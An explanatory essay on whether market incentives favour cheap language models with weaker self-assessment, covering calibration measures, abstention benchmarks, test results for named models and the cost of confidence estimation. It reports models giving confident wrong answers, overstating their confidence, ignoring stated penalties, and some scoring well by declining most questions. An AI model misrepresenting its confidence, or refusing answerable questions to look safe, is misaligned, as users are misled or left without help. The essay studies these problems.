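# Market incentives to deploy cheaper AI models that know less about their own limits

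## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies sell access to these models at published prices, so anyone can easily rank them by price. But price lists don't show how good a model is at self-assessment, which means estimating whether its own answer is right. This gap is the basis for the claim that price competition drives out trustworthy self-assessment, because providing it costs money and customers cannot tell whether they are getting it.

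### Xing's argument

Wei Xing, an assistant professor at the University of Sheffield, made the best-known form of the claim in a September 2025 essay for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Live Science and ScienceAlert reprinted the essay. Tangermann retold it for the technology site Futurism in *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, a headline that goes further than the essay's argument.

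Xing was responding to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, a group mostly at OpenAI. The paper argues that models keep producing confident falsehoods, or "hallucinations", partly because most tests count only correct answers, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". It proposes stating the penalty for a mistake in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* at 75%, a mistake loses 3 points. If the model is exactly 75% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as from declining. If it is less sure, it scores better on average by declining.

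Xing accepted that this would reduce hallucinations and noted that methods for measuring uncertainty have existed for decades, but doubted whether a company selling to consumers would ever use them.

One reason, Xing wrote, is that users accustomed to getting an answer to everything would soon leave if ChatGPT replied "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. Xing calls 30% a conservative figure and derives it from the OpenAI paper, but the paper's example is hypothetical and much narrower. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong. That is weak evidence about the mix of recipes, emails and homework that people bring to a chatbot. As evidence of how users react, Xing cites an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where displays that flagged uncertain readings drew less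 engagement than displays with confident ones, even when the confident readings later proved inaccurate. The anecdote is suggestive, but it concerns people glancing at a display rather than choosing what to pay for.

The other reason is the cost of computation. According to Xing, a model that tracks its uncertainty has to evaluate several possible responses and estimate its confidence in them, and a service handling millions of queries a day would pay for this extra computation on every query. Having the model ask clarifying questions would cost even more. Cheaper chips and electricity would not close the gap, because they would also make it cheaper to answer without tracking uncertainty. The essay gives no figure for the extra computation.

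Xing made an exception for fields where a wrong answer is very expensive, such as chip design, financial trading, supply chains and medical diagnosis. There, the extra computation is worth buying, and the systems "will just have to cost more". Xing's argument therefore implies a divided market, in which consumer products keep guessing while high-stakes users pay for the extra computation.

The essay is about whether a company will add self-assessment to a product, and it doesn't compare cheap models with expensive ones. It supports the claim that price competition favours models that know less about their own limits only if cheap models are worse at self-assessment, and OpenAI had already denied that they are.

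### OpenAI's contrary claim

*Why language models hallucinate*, which OpenAI posted on 5 September 2025 as a summary of the paper, disputes the belief that only larger models can avoid hallucination. OpenAI, which sells both small and large models, wrote that "it can be easier for a small model to know its limits". Its example is a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can simply answer that it doesn't know the language, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is. OpenAI added that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

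The small model in this example abstains, meaning that it declines to answer when it could have guessed. Abstention is easiest for a model that knows nothing about a subject, because it can decline every question. Most cheap commercial models have considerable but patchy knowledge of most subjects, so they have to sort the questions they can handle from the ones they can't. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model called Beam, says that too little abstention produces confident errors and too much produces a model that is safe and unhelpful.

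The remark about computation depends on what "calibrated" means. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage. A language model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Calibration in this sense can still be useless. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper. A model that gets every question wrong and reports 0% confidence each time has no calibration error. A buyer needs a model whose confidence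 is high on right answers and low on wrong ones.

The mathematics in the 2025 paper uses a much weaker definition of calibration, which applies to the model as a predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues check it at a single cut-off, by comparing the total probability the model gives to all the texts it rates as likelier than the cut-off with those texts' share of real text. A model that gives every possible text the same probability passes, even if it has learned nothing about the language. Because this kind of calibration is so easy to achieve, a buyer can't use it to judge what it costs to separate good answers from bad. The *Nature* version does not repeat the claim about small models. OpenAI may still be right about them, but its published argument doesn't establish the claim.

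*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses "calibrated" in the same technical sense, which explains the apparent paradox in its title. A model that predicts text faithfully will supply a birthday where a sentence calls for one, whether or not it has ever seen the correct date. That result applies to models that have only been trained to predict text. Developers can still train a model afterwards to abstain, which is why OpenAI also lists the inevitability of hallucination among the mistaken beliefs.

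### How companies make models cheap, and who sells them

Developers train a model once, at great expense, and then run it every time someone asks a question. Running the model is called inference. When a customer asks about a parking fine and gets an answer, the seller pays for the computing used to produce it.

Sellers charge for inference by the token, counting both the tokens a customer sends and the tokens the customer receives. A token is a piece of text, either a whole word or a fragment. In one example from Kalai and colleagues, a model reads "DEEPSEEK" as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens received, a 500-token answer costs a tenth of a cent, and drafting it three times to see whether the drafts agree costs three tenths. The difference is tiny for one person, but for a firm with ten million such queries a month, drafting three times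 raises the bill for tokens received from $10,000 to $30,000.

Developers can reduce a model's cost in several ways. In distillation, they train a cheaper model to imitate a more capable one. A company could collect a large model's answers to 100,000 customer questions and train a small model to reproduce them. Quantization keeps the model's design but stores its numbers less precisely, like rounding 0.7312 to 0.73. Storing the numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 takes a quarter of the memory. Neither technique specifically targets a model's ability to assess its own limits, so testing is needed to find out whether the cheaper model keeps that ability.

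A router is software that saves money by choosing which model answers each query. It might send "What is the capital of France?" to a cheap model and a question about inheritance tax to an expensive one. In a variant called a cascade, the cheap model tries every query first and passes on the hard ones. If the cascade relies on the cheap model's own confidence, that confidence needs to be lower when the model is likely to be wrong, so self-assessment can save money here as well as cost money.

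Up to five parties may be involved in supplying and using a model's answer. Suppose an insurer puts an assistant on its website. A developer, such as OpenAI or Google, trained the model and set how readily it abstains. A hosting company runs it, and if the developer has released the model for download, rival hosts can offer it at different prices, quantized or not. A routing platform such as OpenRouter may connect customers to models from many developers through one point of access. Kalai and colleagues used OpenRouter to reach models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic for the experiments in their *Nature* paper. The insurer is the business customer, which picks the model or the router and pays for the tokens. The policyholder is the end user, who pays nothing for the answer and probably doesn't know which model produced it.

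If the assistant wrongly tells the policyholder that the policy covers flood damage, the policyholder takes the loss first. The loss reaches the insurer only through a complaint or a lawsuit, and may never reach the developer, the host or the router. One firm often fills several of these roles (OpenAI develops models, hosts them and sells them directly to consumers). Fewer firms are then involved, but the customer still takes the loss first.

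### Four premises

The claim about the market combines four statements, and each could be true or false on its own:

1. Self-assessment costs the seller extra.
2. Cheaper models have less of it.
3. Buyers cannot see the difference.
4. Sellers who leave it out therefore win business from sellers who supply it.

The extra computation needed to estimate a model's confidence depends heavily on the method. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed the model a question (who was the first president of the United States?) with a proposed answer (George Washington), asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability it put on "true" as its confidence. This adds one short query. A sampling-based estimate adds more, because the model has to answer the same question several times to show how far its answers agree. In the version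 that Kalai and colleagues tried, the model answers twice, a further run judges whether the two answers are consistent, and the model abstains if they are not. This takes three runs of inference instead of one.

Developers can also train a model to abstain when it is unsure. In one set of exercises, Beam's developers gave every abstention a reward of 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says these exercises made up about 3% of the material in that stage of training. A developer pays for such training once, and the method doesn't require a second draft of each answer afterwards. Xing's cost argument therefore applies much better to repeated sampling than to trained abstention, which it fits rather badly.

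Researchers disagree about whether smaller models are worse at judging their own answers. *Second Guess* (2026), a paper on models small enough to run on a phone, takes it as established that smaller models are more overconfident. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) argues that small models judge their own answers as reliably as much larger ones. Both papers are about size, but the market claim is about price. Size and price usually go together, but a host can quantize a large model and sell it at a discount, and a developer can charge a high price for a small model that reasons at length before it answers.

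A confident wrong answer reads just like a confident right one, so buyers can tell models apart only by asking each model many questions with known answers and counting its confident errors. An insurer with a year of logged queries could do this, but a policyholder with one question about a flood can't. Even the insurer's count applies only to the model it tested, and a host or router may later send its queries to another.

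The conclusion depends on the last premise, where two parts of the argument seem to conflict. In Xing's account, users leave a model that abstains, which means they notice abstention. The claim about hidden quality is that they don't notice when self-assessment is missing. Both can be true, because an "I don't know" annoys the user immediately, while a confident error may come to light weeks later, in front of somebody else, or never. A seller who supplies good self-assessment then pays for the computing and annoys users, but gets little credit for the errors it prevents. This changes when errors harm the buyer, as they do for the high-stakes users Xing exempts.

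The market claim depends on some of these statements more than others. If cheap models judge themselves as well as expensive ones do, buyers don't lose any self-assessment ability by choosing a cheap one. If buyers can measure the difference, sellers can charge for better self-assessment. But the claim could still hold if self-assessment costs almost nothing, because consumer companies might leave it out anyway if their customers don't like being told "I don't know".

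## Testing whether a cheaper model knows its limits

The second premise, that cheaper models know less about their own limits, is the easiest of the four to check, because anyone can put the same questions to a cheap model and an expensive one. But the result depends on the measure used, and the same set of answers can show the cheap model doing better on one measure and worse on another.

### Measures based on stated confidence

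Suppose the insurer tries two assistants on ten questions about its policies and asks each to state its confidence in every answer. Each gets six right. Assistant A gives 60% confidence every time. Assistant B gives 90% on each of its six right answers and 50% on each of its four wrong ones. B is more useful because the insurer can use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

Expected calibration error, the usual measure in research, nevertheless favours A. The tester groups the answers by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, use ten groups of equal width. With *N* answers in all and *n* in a given group, the formula is:

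expected calibration error = sum over groups of (*n*/*N*) × |share right − average confidence|

A's answers all fall into one group, where confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so its calibration error is 0. B's is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a model that is always right has the worst possible calibration error if it always reports 0% confidence.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and B scores 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.106, so the measure correctly rates B as better. However, it mixes how much an assistant knows with how well it judges its own answers. An assistant that is right 19 times in 20 and gives 95% confidence every time scores about 0.05, which beats B, even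 though its confidence doesn't help identify the one answer in 20 that is wrong.

Testers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure only how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. B scores 1, and A scores 0.5, no better than chance. But the AUROC depends only on the order of the percentages. If B gave 9% and 5% instead of 90% and 50%, it would still score 1, but an insurer that passed along only answers above 80% would pass along none.

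A buyer may care most about the error rate at a given share of questions answered. If the insurer wants the assistant to handle 60% of queries, it keeps the 60% of answers with the highest confidence and counts the mistakes among them. B makes no mistakes in this group, but A's answers all have the same confidence, so the insurer has to pick six at random and can expect 40% of them to be wrong. This error rate applies only to the share the buyer chose, and a more accurate model will do well on it even if its confidence scores rank its answers badly.

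Wang and colleagues use the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which is the average accuracy of the remaining answers across all possible shares discarded, starting with the least confident. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the area equals the model's accuracy, so a high value can reflect high overall accuracy as well as confidence scores that rank right answers above wrong ones.

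### Measures based on answers and refusals

Chatbots don't usually give a percentage for how confident they are in an answer, so Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks models, uses two measures that can be calculated from just a record of which questions the model got right, got wrong or declined.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the firm's test. It has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. One asks which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. The model has no web search, and its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The two measures are:

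hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version introduced in October 2026, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on both accuracy and net score. At its maximum effort setting, which lets it do the most reasoning before it answers, the model got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67. It therefore got about 79 − 67 = 12% wrong. Since 21% of its responses were not correct, its hallucination rate was about 12 ÷ 21 = 57%. (Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

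Fable 5.2 was wrong on about one question in eight. The 57% rate covers only the questions the model failed to get right, so it does not mean that most of what the model writes is false. On those questions, the model guessed more often than it declined.

This makes the hallucination rate a poor guide to how many errors a buyer will see. If two models each give 12 wrong answers to 100 questions, but one gets 79 right and the other 40, the first is far more helpful. Yet its hallucination rate is 57%, compared with 20% for the second.

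A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues note that this score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested, since only three scored above zero. They suggest that a future version of the test could halve the penalty for wrong answers. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that declined every question would still score 0.

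Scores from different versions of the test are not comparable. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions that had become too easy and those it had made public, added new ones, and revised others that were ambiguous or wrong. These changes alone lower most models' scores.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests report only accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to test the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 49% right and about 44% wrong without the check, and 42% right and about 14% wrong with it. The check removed roughly two-thirds of the errors, but a company that compared the two versions on accuracy alone would choose the one without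 the check.

The same thing happened with two of OpenAI's small models. The older o4-mini scored higher on accuracy, getting 20.6% right to GPT-5-mini's 16.0%, but it got 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest.

Kalai and colleagues also looked at ten evaluations that popular leaderboards rely on. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even under its grading guide, "I don't know" could score below an answer containing factual errors.

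As a remedy, they propose the open rubric, a question that states its own scoring rule. The penalty described earlier, *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake where *t* is the confidence needed to answer, is equivalent to giving 1 point for a correct answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for a mistake. (Subtracting *t* from each of these scores and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the earlier rule.) Artificial Analysis's net score is the case where *t* is 50% and a mistake loses 1 point. Under that score, a guess with a 51% chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining, which is reasonable for a pub quiz but too risky for advice about flood cover.

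Telling a model the scoring rule shows whether its low accuracy comes from caution or ignorance. When told that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini cut the share of questions it declined from 63.2% to 1.5% and narrowly overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%. Its accuracy had been low in the ordinary test because it withheld answers it could have guessed.

Four expensive models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) also answered questions with stated penalties. All four had a better net score with a stated penalty of 1 point than with no stated rule. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, each scored below zero unless it used the consistency check. Without the check, each would have scored higher by declining every question.

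An open rubric measures what a model can do when it is told how its answers will be scored. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely include a confidence threshold in a real question, so a buyer also needs to know how the model behaves without one.

Some rankings have started to penalise guessing. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the current version of Artificial Analysis's main Intelligence Index, and avoiding hallucinations on the same test makes up another 5%. In a second ranking, the Decision Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) now scores each response from 0 to 100. Right answers score above 50 and wrong ones below, and how far from 50 depends on the model's confidence. The firm also words the "I don't know" option in ten different ways, which makes it harder for a model to do well by learning one stock phrase.

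### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

A buyer might try to control a cheap model by telling it how serious mistakes are. Wang and colleagues tested this with a method they call RiskEval. They gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They told the models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, which they varied up to 100.

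If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ points, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. The models' behaviour barely changed as the penalty rose, and they still answered nearly every question at the highest penalties.

The models' stated confidence didn't change much either, which is appropriate because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the models often failed to base their decisions on that confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 points or more, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, well below the level that would justify answering. Only 26% of its decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence. An explicit instruction to use that confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

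The researchers then discarded every answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold, instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. To compare penalties of different sizes, they divided each average score by 1 + λ. On this scale, GPT-5-mini improved from −0.537 to −0.087, and the cheaper GPT-5-nano improved from −0.688 to −0.004. A buyer could apply such a rule with a few lines of software. But both models still scored below 0, the score for refusing every question, so on these questions the rule helped mainly by discarding answers.

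The two studies' results for GPT-5-mini seem to conflict. Its behaviour changed dramatically when Kalai and colleagues told it that wrong answers carried no penalty, but hardly at all when Wang and colleagues told it that mistakes would be heavily penalised. The wording may explain part of this, because RiskEval's instructions describe the model as a "careful expert test-taker" and ask for its best answer, which could encourage it to answer. The questions also differed, since SimpleQA asks for obscure facts and RiskEval's tests mostly require reasoning. Both studies found far too little caution at high penalties, so a buyer shouldn't assume that telling a model about the penalty for errors will make it cautious enough.

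### Cheap and expensive models from the same maker

A fair test of the market claim compares models that one company sold at the same time, using the same version of a benchmark. Two pairs from late 2025 allow this comparison. Jackson and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on version 1 of AA-Omniscience, and Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 on SimpleQA at their default settings.

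| Model | Price tier | Test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Low | AA-Omniscience, version 1 | 16% | 26% | about −6 | about 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | High | AA-Omniscience, version 1 | 36% | 48% | 4.8 | about 54% |
| GPT-5-mini | Low | SimpleQA | 16% | about 25% | about −5 | about 43% |
| GPT-5 | High | SimpleQA | 49% | about 86% | about 5 | about 53% |

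The figures marked "about" follow by arithmetic from the published ones, and the last column leaves out partly correct answers. The launch article for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5, priced between the two other Claude models, had the same 48% hallucination rate as Opus. (The article gives Haiku's rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another. The paper has 26%.)

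The hallucination rates in both pairs contradict the claim that cheaper models are worse at assessing their own limits. The cheaper models declined to answer much more often and gave fewer wrong answers overall. Haiku was wrong on about 22% of all questions and Opus on about 31%.

But when the cheap models did answer, they were right less often than the expensive models, by 10 to 12 percentage points (last column). Their greater caution didn't make up for their weaker knowledge. If an insurer passes declined questions to its staff, the cheap model would give customers fewer wrong answers in total but send the staff many more questions. An insurer that publishes whatever the assistant writes has less reason to trust each answer from the cheap model.

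Neither result shows which model is better at telling its own right answers from its wrong ones. That would require comparing them at the same share of questions answered, or by AUROC. The closest published figures come from RiskEval, where GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini swap places depending on the measure:

| Test and measure | GPT-5-nano (cheaper) | GPT-5-mini | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: expected calibration error | 0.473 | 0.567 | nano |
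| Humanity's Last Exam: Brier score | 0.327 | 0.492 | nano |
| Humanity's Last Exam: area under accuracy–rejection curve | 0.187 | 0.259 | mini |
| GPQA Diamond: expected calibration error | 0.088 | 0.087 | about equal |
| GPQA Diamond: Brier score | 0.180 | 0.146 | mini |
| GPQA Diamond: area under accuracy–rejection curve | 0.827 | 0.916 | mini |

GPT-5-nano looks better calibrated than GPT-5-mini on Humanity's Last Exam because both models got most answers wrong and GPT-5-nano's average confidence was lower, at 51% against 69%. That advantage disappears on the easier GPQA questions. GPT-5-mini has the larger area under the curve on both tests, but some or all of that difference may come from its greater knowledge. The figures for Humanity's Last Exam are also based on only 128 questions at each penalty level, though they are enough to show that a seller of either model could find a measure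 that favors it.

A model can also be expensive because it reasons at length before answering, and RiskEval gives a clearer result for this case. It tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning reduced the model's calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam from 0.740 to 0.494 and raised the area under its accuracy–rejection curve from 0.140 to 0.417. The improvement on GPQA was much smaller. Extra computation can therefore improve a model's self-assessment, at least on hard questions.

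Across all the models they tested, Jackson and colleagues found that those with higher net scores generally cost more to run on the test. One exception was Haiku 4.5, which had a better net score than GPT-5 at high effort, even though GPT-5 was substantially more expensive. But net score depends on knowledge as well as restraint. Among models whose size was public, larger ones got more questions right but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates.

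Newer results don't show a steady relationship between price and restraint either. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum effort. Astra cost two and a half times as much per token, so this comparison supports the market claim, although Astra is newer and its training may matter more than its price. But one of the lowest rates overall came from a tiny model.

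### Low rates reached by refusing

On version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), comes third at 8%. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

A model this small can't store many obscure facts, so it can reach such a rate only by declining most questions. Suppose LFM3-1.7B knew 5% of the answers. A rate of 8% would mean that it got 7.6% of all questions wrong and declined 87.4%. Its net score would be −2.6, slightly worse than if it had declined every question, and only about 40% of the answers it gave would be right. This hypothetical example shows that a model can have one of the lowest hallucination rates in the world and still be wrong most of the times it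 answers.

The low rate still shows that the model seldom invents an answer to a question it can't handle, which is what a buyer wants from a cheap model that passes hard queries to a better one. But it doesn't show that the model can tell which questions it can handle. Strong models can have low rates too. Gemini 4 Argon, one of the two Google models, ranks just behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the Intelligence Index.

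Asking a model about real things as well as invented ones helps show whether it recognizes what it doesn't know or just refuses often. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) did this with bacteria in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*. They asked 57 models how much they knew about each of 200 invented species names, such as "*Solispira lumina*", and told the models to reply "NA" if a name wasn't a real species.

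OpenAI's GPT-5-nano ranked first, rejecting 99.5% of the 200 invented names, while the much more expensive GPT-5 rejected 97.5%. That difference of four names is too small to show that the cheaper model is better at recognizing its limits, but it gives no sign that it is worse. Another small model, llama-3.2-3b-instruct, rejected just 8%, so a buyer can learn little from price alone. Across the whole group, larger and newer models generally did better.

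Münch and colleagues then asked 22 of the models about 3,884 real species. GPT-5-nano answered "NA" about twice as often as most of the others, so some of its success with the invented names came from a general tendency to answer "NA". GPT-4o-mini, another cheap model, erred in the opposite direction. It rated its knowledge as extensive for 1,391 of the species, while the older and larger GPT-4 did so for 111. GPT-4's ratings also followed the amount of information available online much more closely than GPT-4o-mini's did.

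The ratings did carry some information about accuracy. When the models described the species' traits, they averaged 72.6% where they had rated their knowledge of the species as limited and 79.7% where they had rated it as extensive, on an accuracy measure that gives rare and common traits equal weight. For one trait, how a species reacts to the Gram stain used to classify bacteria, keeping only the "extensive" cases raised accuracy from 69.5% to 98.1%. For tolerance of extreme environments, the same filter lowered accuracy by 7 points.

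The insurer can copy this design by mixing invented policy clauses with real ones. If a cheap assistant rejects every invented clause but also a third of the real ones, the insurer learns how well the assistant avoids making things up and how much extra work it will leave for staff.

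## Costing self-assessment and deciding when it pays for itself

The market claim depends on self-assessment costing the seller extra. Xing's version assumes that the model generates several answers to every query, which is the most expensive way to estimate confidence. Other methods add almost nothing to the cost of a query, although some need a training run first.

### Methods that use a single answer

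A language model calculates a probability for each token it might write next, so whoever runs it can get a rough confidence estimate at almost no extra cost. They average the probabilities of the tokens it wrote, for example with a geometric mean, so that long answers don't score lower merely for being long.

But these probabilities reflect wording as well as facts. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, give the example of a model that can name Berlin as Germany's capital in several different sentences. These sentences share the probability, so any one of them can look doubtful even if the model would name Berlin every time.

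Many buyers can't get the probabilities. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on three models, but could test the one that needs probabilities only on Meta's Llama 3 8B, which anyone can download. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite didn't provide them.

A newer variant uses logits, the raw scores a model computes before converting them into probabilities. The conversion keeps the scores' relative sizes but discards their absolute sizes. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, average the few most extreme token scores and stop reading once new tokens no longer change that set. The method often works before the answer is complete, but it failed on Llama 3 with questions about medical records.

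Asking the model to state its confidence works through any interface. A 30-token instruction and a 10-token reply would add about 4% to the bill worked out below. But models tend to overstate their confidence. Hager and colleagues suggest this may be because the people who rate answers during training prefer ones with few signs of doubt. Telling a model to say "I don't know" when unsure is just as cheap, but the effect is very unpredictable. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of questions in Zong and colleagues' tests, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

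Zong and colleagues' method, I-CALM, is a longer prompt that asks the model for an answer and a confidence figure. It tells the model that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0.4. Answering at confidence *p* therefore earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, which beats saying "I don't know" only when *p* is above 70%. The points exist only in the prompt and don't change the model. The prompt also lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. If it took 200 extra tokens, it would add about 10% to the bill below.

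Whenever a model declined a question, the researchers asked it for its best guess, so they could count how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. For the confidence cut-off, the researchers discarded the answers with the lowest stated confidence until the share answered matched I-CALM's.

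| Method | Questions answered | Given answers that were wrong | Errors withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 97% | 53% | 5% | 1% |
| "Say 'I don't know' if unsure" | 29% | 22% | 88% | 53% |
| Confidence cut-off | 56% | 32% | 66% | 18% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 19% |

On this model, the plain cut-off did slightly better than I-CALM, but I-CALM's confidence figures were better calibrated. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM beat the best alternative by an average of 28.7%, measured by the share of errors withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. Most of that average comes from Llama 3 8B, where I-CALM was 78% better. It was 16% better on Gemini and 8% worse on GPT-5 mini. A buyer should therefore try a cut-off on the model it plans to use before writing anything more elaborate.

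A separate test of the payoffs helps explain why Wang and colleagues saw so little response to stated penalties. Raising the penalty for a mistake from 1 point to 100 left the share of errors withheld almost unchanged, at 47% instead of 48%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 lifted it to 78%, but the share of right answers withheld also rose, from 10% to 32%. (Any model that was really maximising its points would have declined every question, since a right answer earned only 1.)

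### Moving the cost into training

A probe is a small program that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a question, to predict whether the answer will be right. To build one, a developer records the activations for a few thousand questions, marks the model's answers, and trains the probe to predict which ones were right. The probe adds very little computation to each query and can give its estimate before the model writes anything. A developer without an answer key can instead train the probe to predict how much the model's answers to the same question would disagree, which requires sampling several answers per question during training.

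Only whoever runs the model can read its activations. A buyer can build a probe for an open model that it hosts itself, but for a closed model it depends on the seller. Zhu and colleagues also built an estimator that reads only the question, using a separate small model. On news questions answered by Qwen3.5-4B, its AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.750 for their logit method. (An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

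In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict the range of answers a model would give. They had each model answer each of 4,000 questions 32 times and converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The network learned to predict from the model's activations how those meanings would be spread out, and a wide spread indicates low confidence. The network has at most about 10 million parameters, while the models have 3 to 8 billion. It can also check a finished answer by measuring how well the answer fits the predicted range.

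Hager and colleagues instead trained the model to estimate its own confidence. Their models answered each of 20,000 questions 100 times, and the researchers counted how often each answer came up. They used an answer key to convert these frequencies into probabilities of being correct, since an answer that comes up 90 times in 100 might be right only 70% of the time. They then trained the model to attach one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", to its answers. The finished model generates one answer per query, plus a few extra tokens for the confidence phrase.

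Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model's better outputs during training, can also improve stated confidence. Suppose the developer subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome, as in the Brier score. For an answer that is right with probability *p*, the expected penalty is:

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *c* equals *p*, so the model gets the most reward by stating its true chance of being right. Beam's developers used a simpler version of this idea in the rewards for abstention described earlier.

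A busy service soon recovers the one-off cost of such training. Hager and colleagues' recipe needs 2 million sampled answers, which would cost $400 at $0.0002 each, the price of a short answer from GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model. Avoiding ten extra samples on a live query saves between $0.0016 and $0.002, so the training samples would pay for themselves after 200,000 to 260,000 queries. A firm with ten million queries a month would handle that many within a day. It would also have to pay for the answer key and the training run, and repeat the work whenever it changed models.

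But many buyers can't do this training themselves. OpenAI is winding down the service that lets customers fine-tune its models and has closed it to new users. New customers therefore depend on OpenAI to train its models to assess themselves better, unless they switch to an open model.

### Longer reasoning and repeated sampling

A model that reasons at length before it answers generates many more tokens, and the customer pays for them. eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells customer-service software, says Anthropic charges the output rate for this "thinking". Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A 300-token answer to a 500-token query therefore costs $0.01. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning first, it would cost $0.06.

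In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) found that reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per query as other models on hard mathematics questions and took up to ten times as long. Buyers mostly pay for reasoning to get more right answers, but better self-assessment can come with it, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.2 in the tests described earlier.

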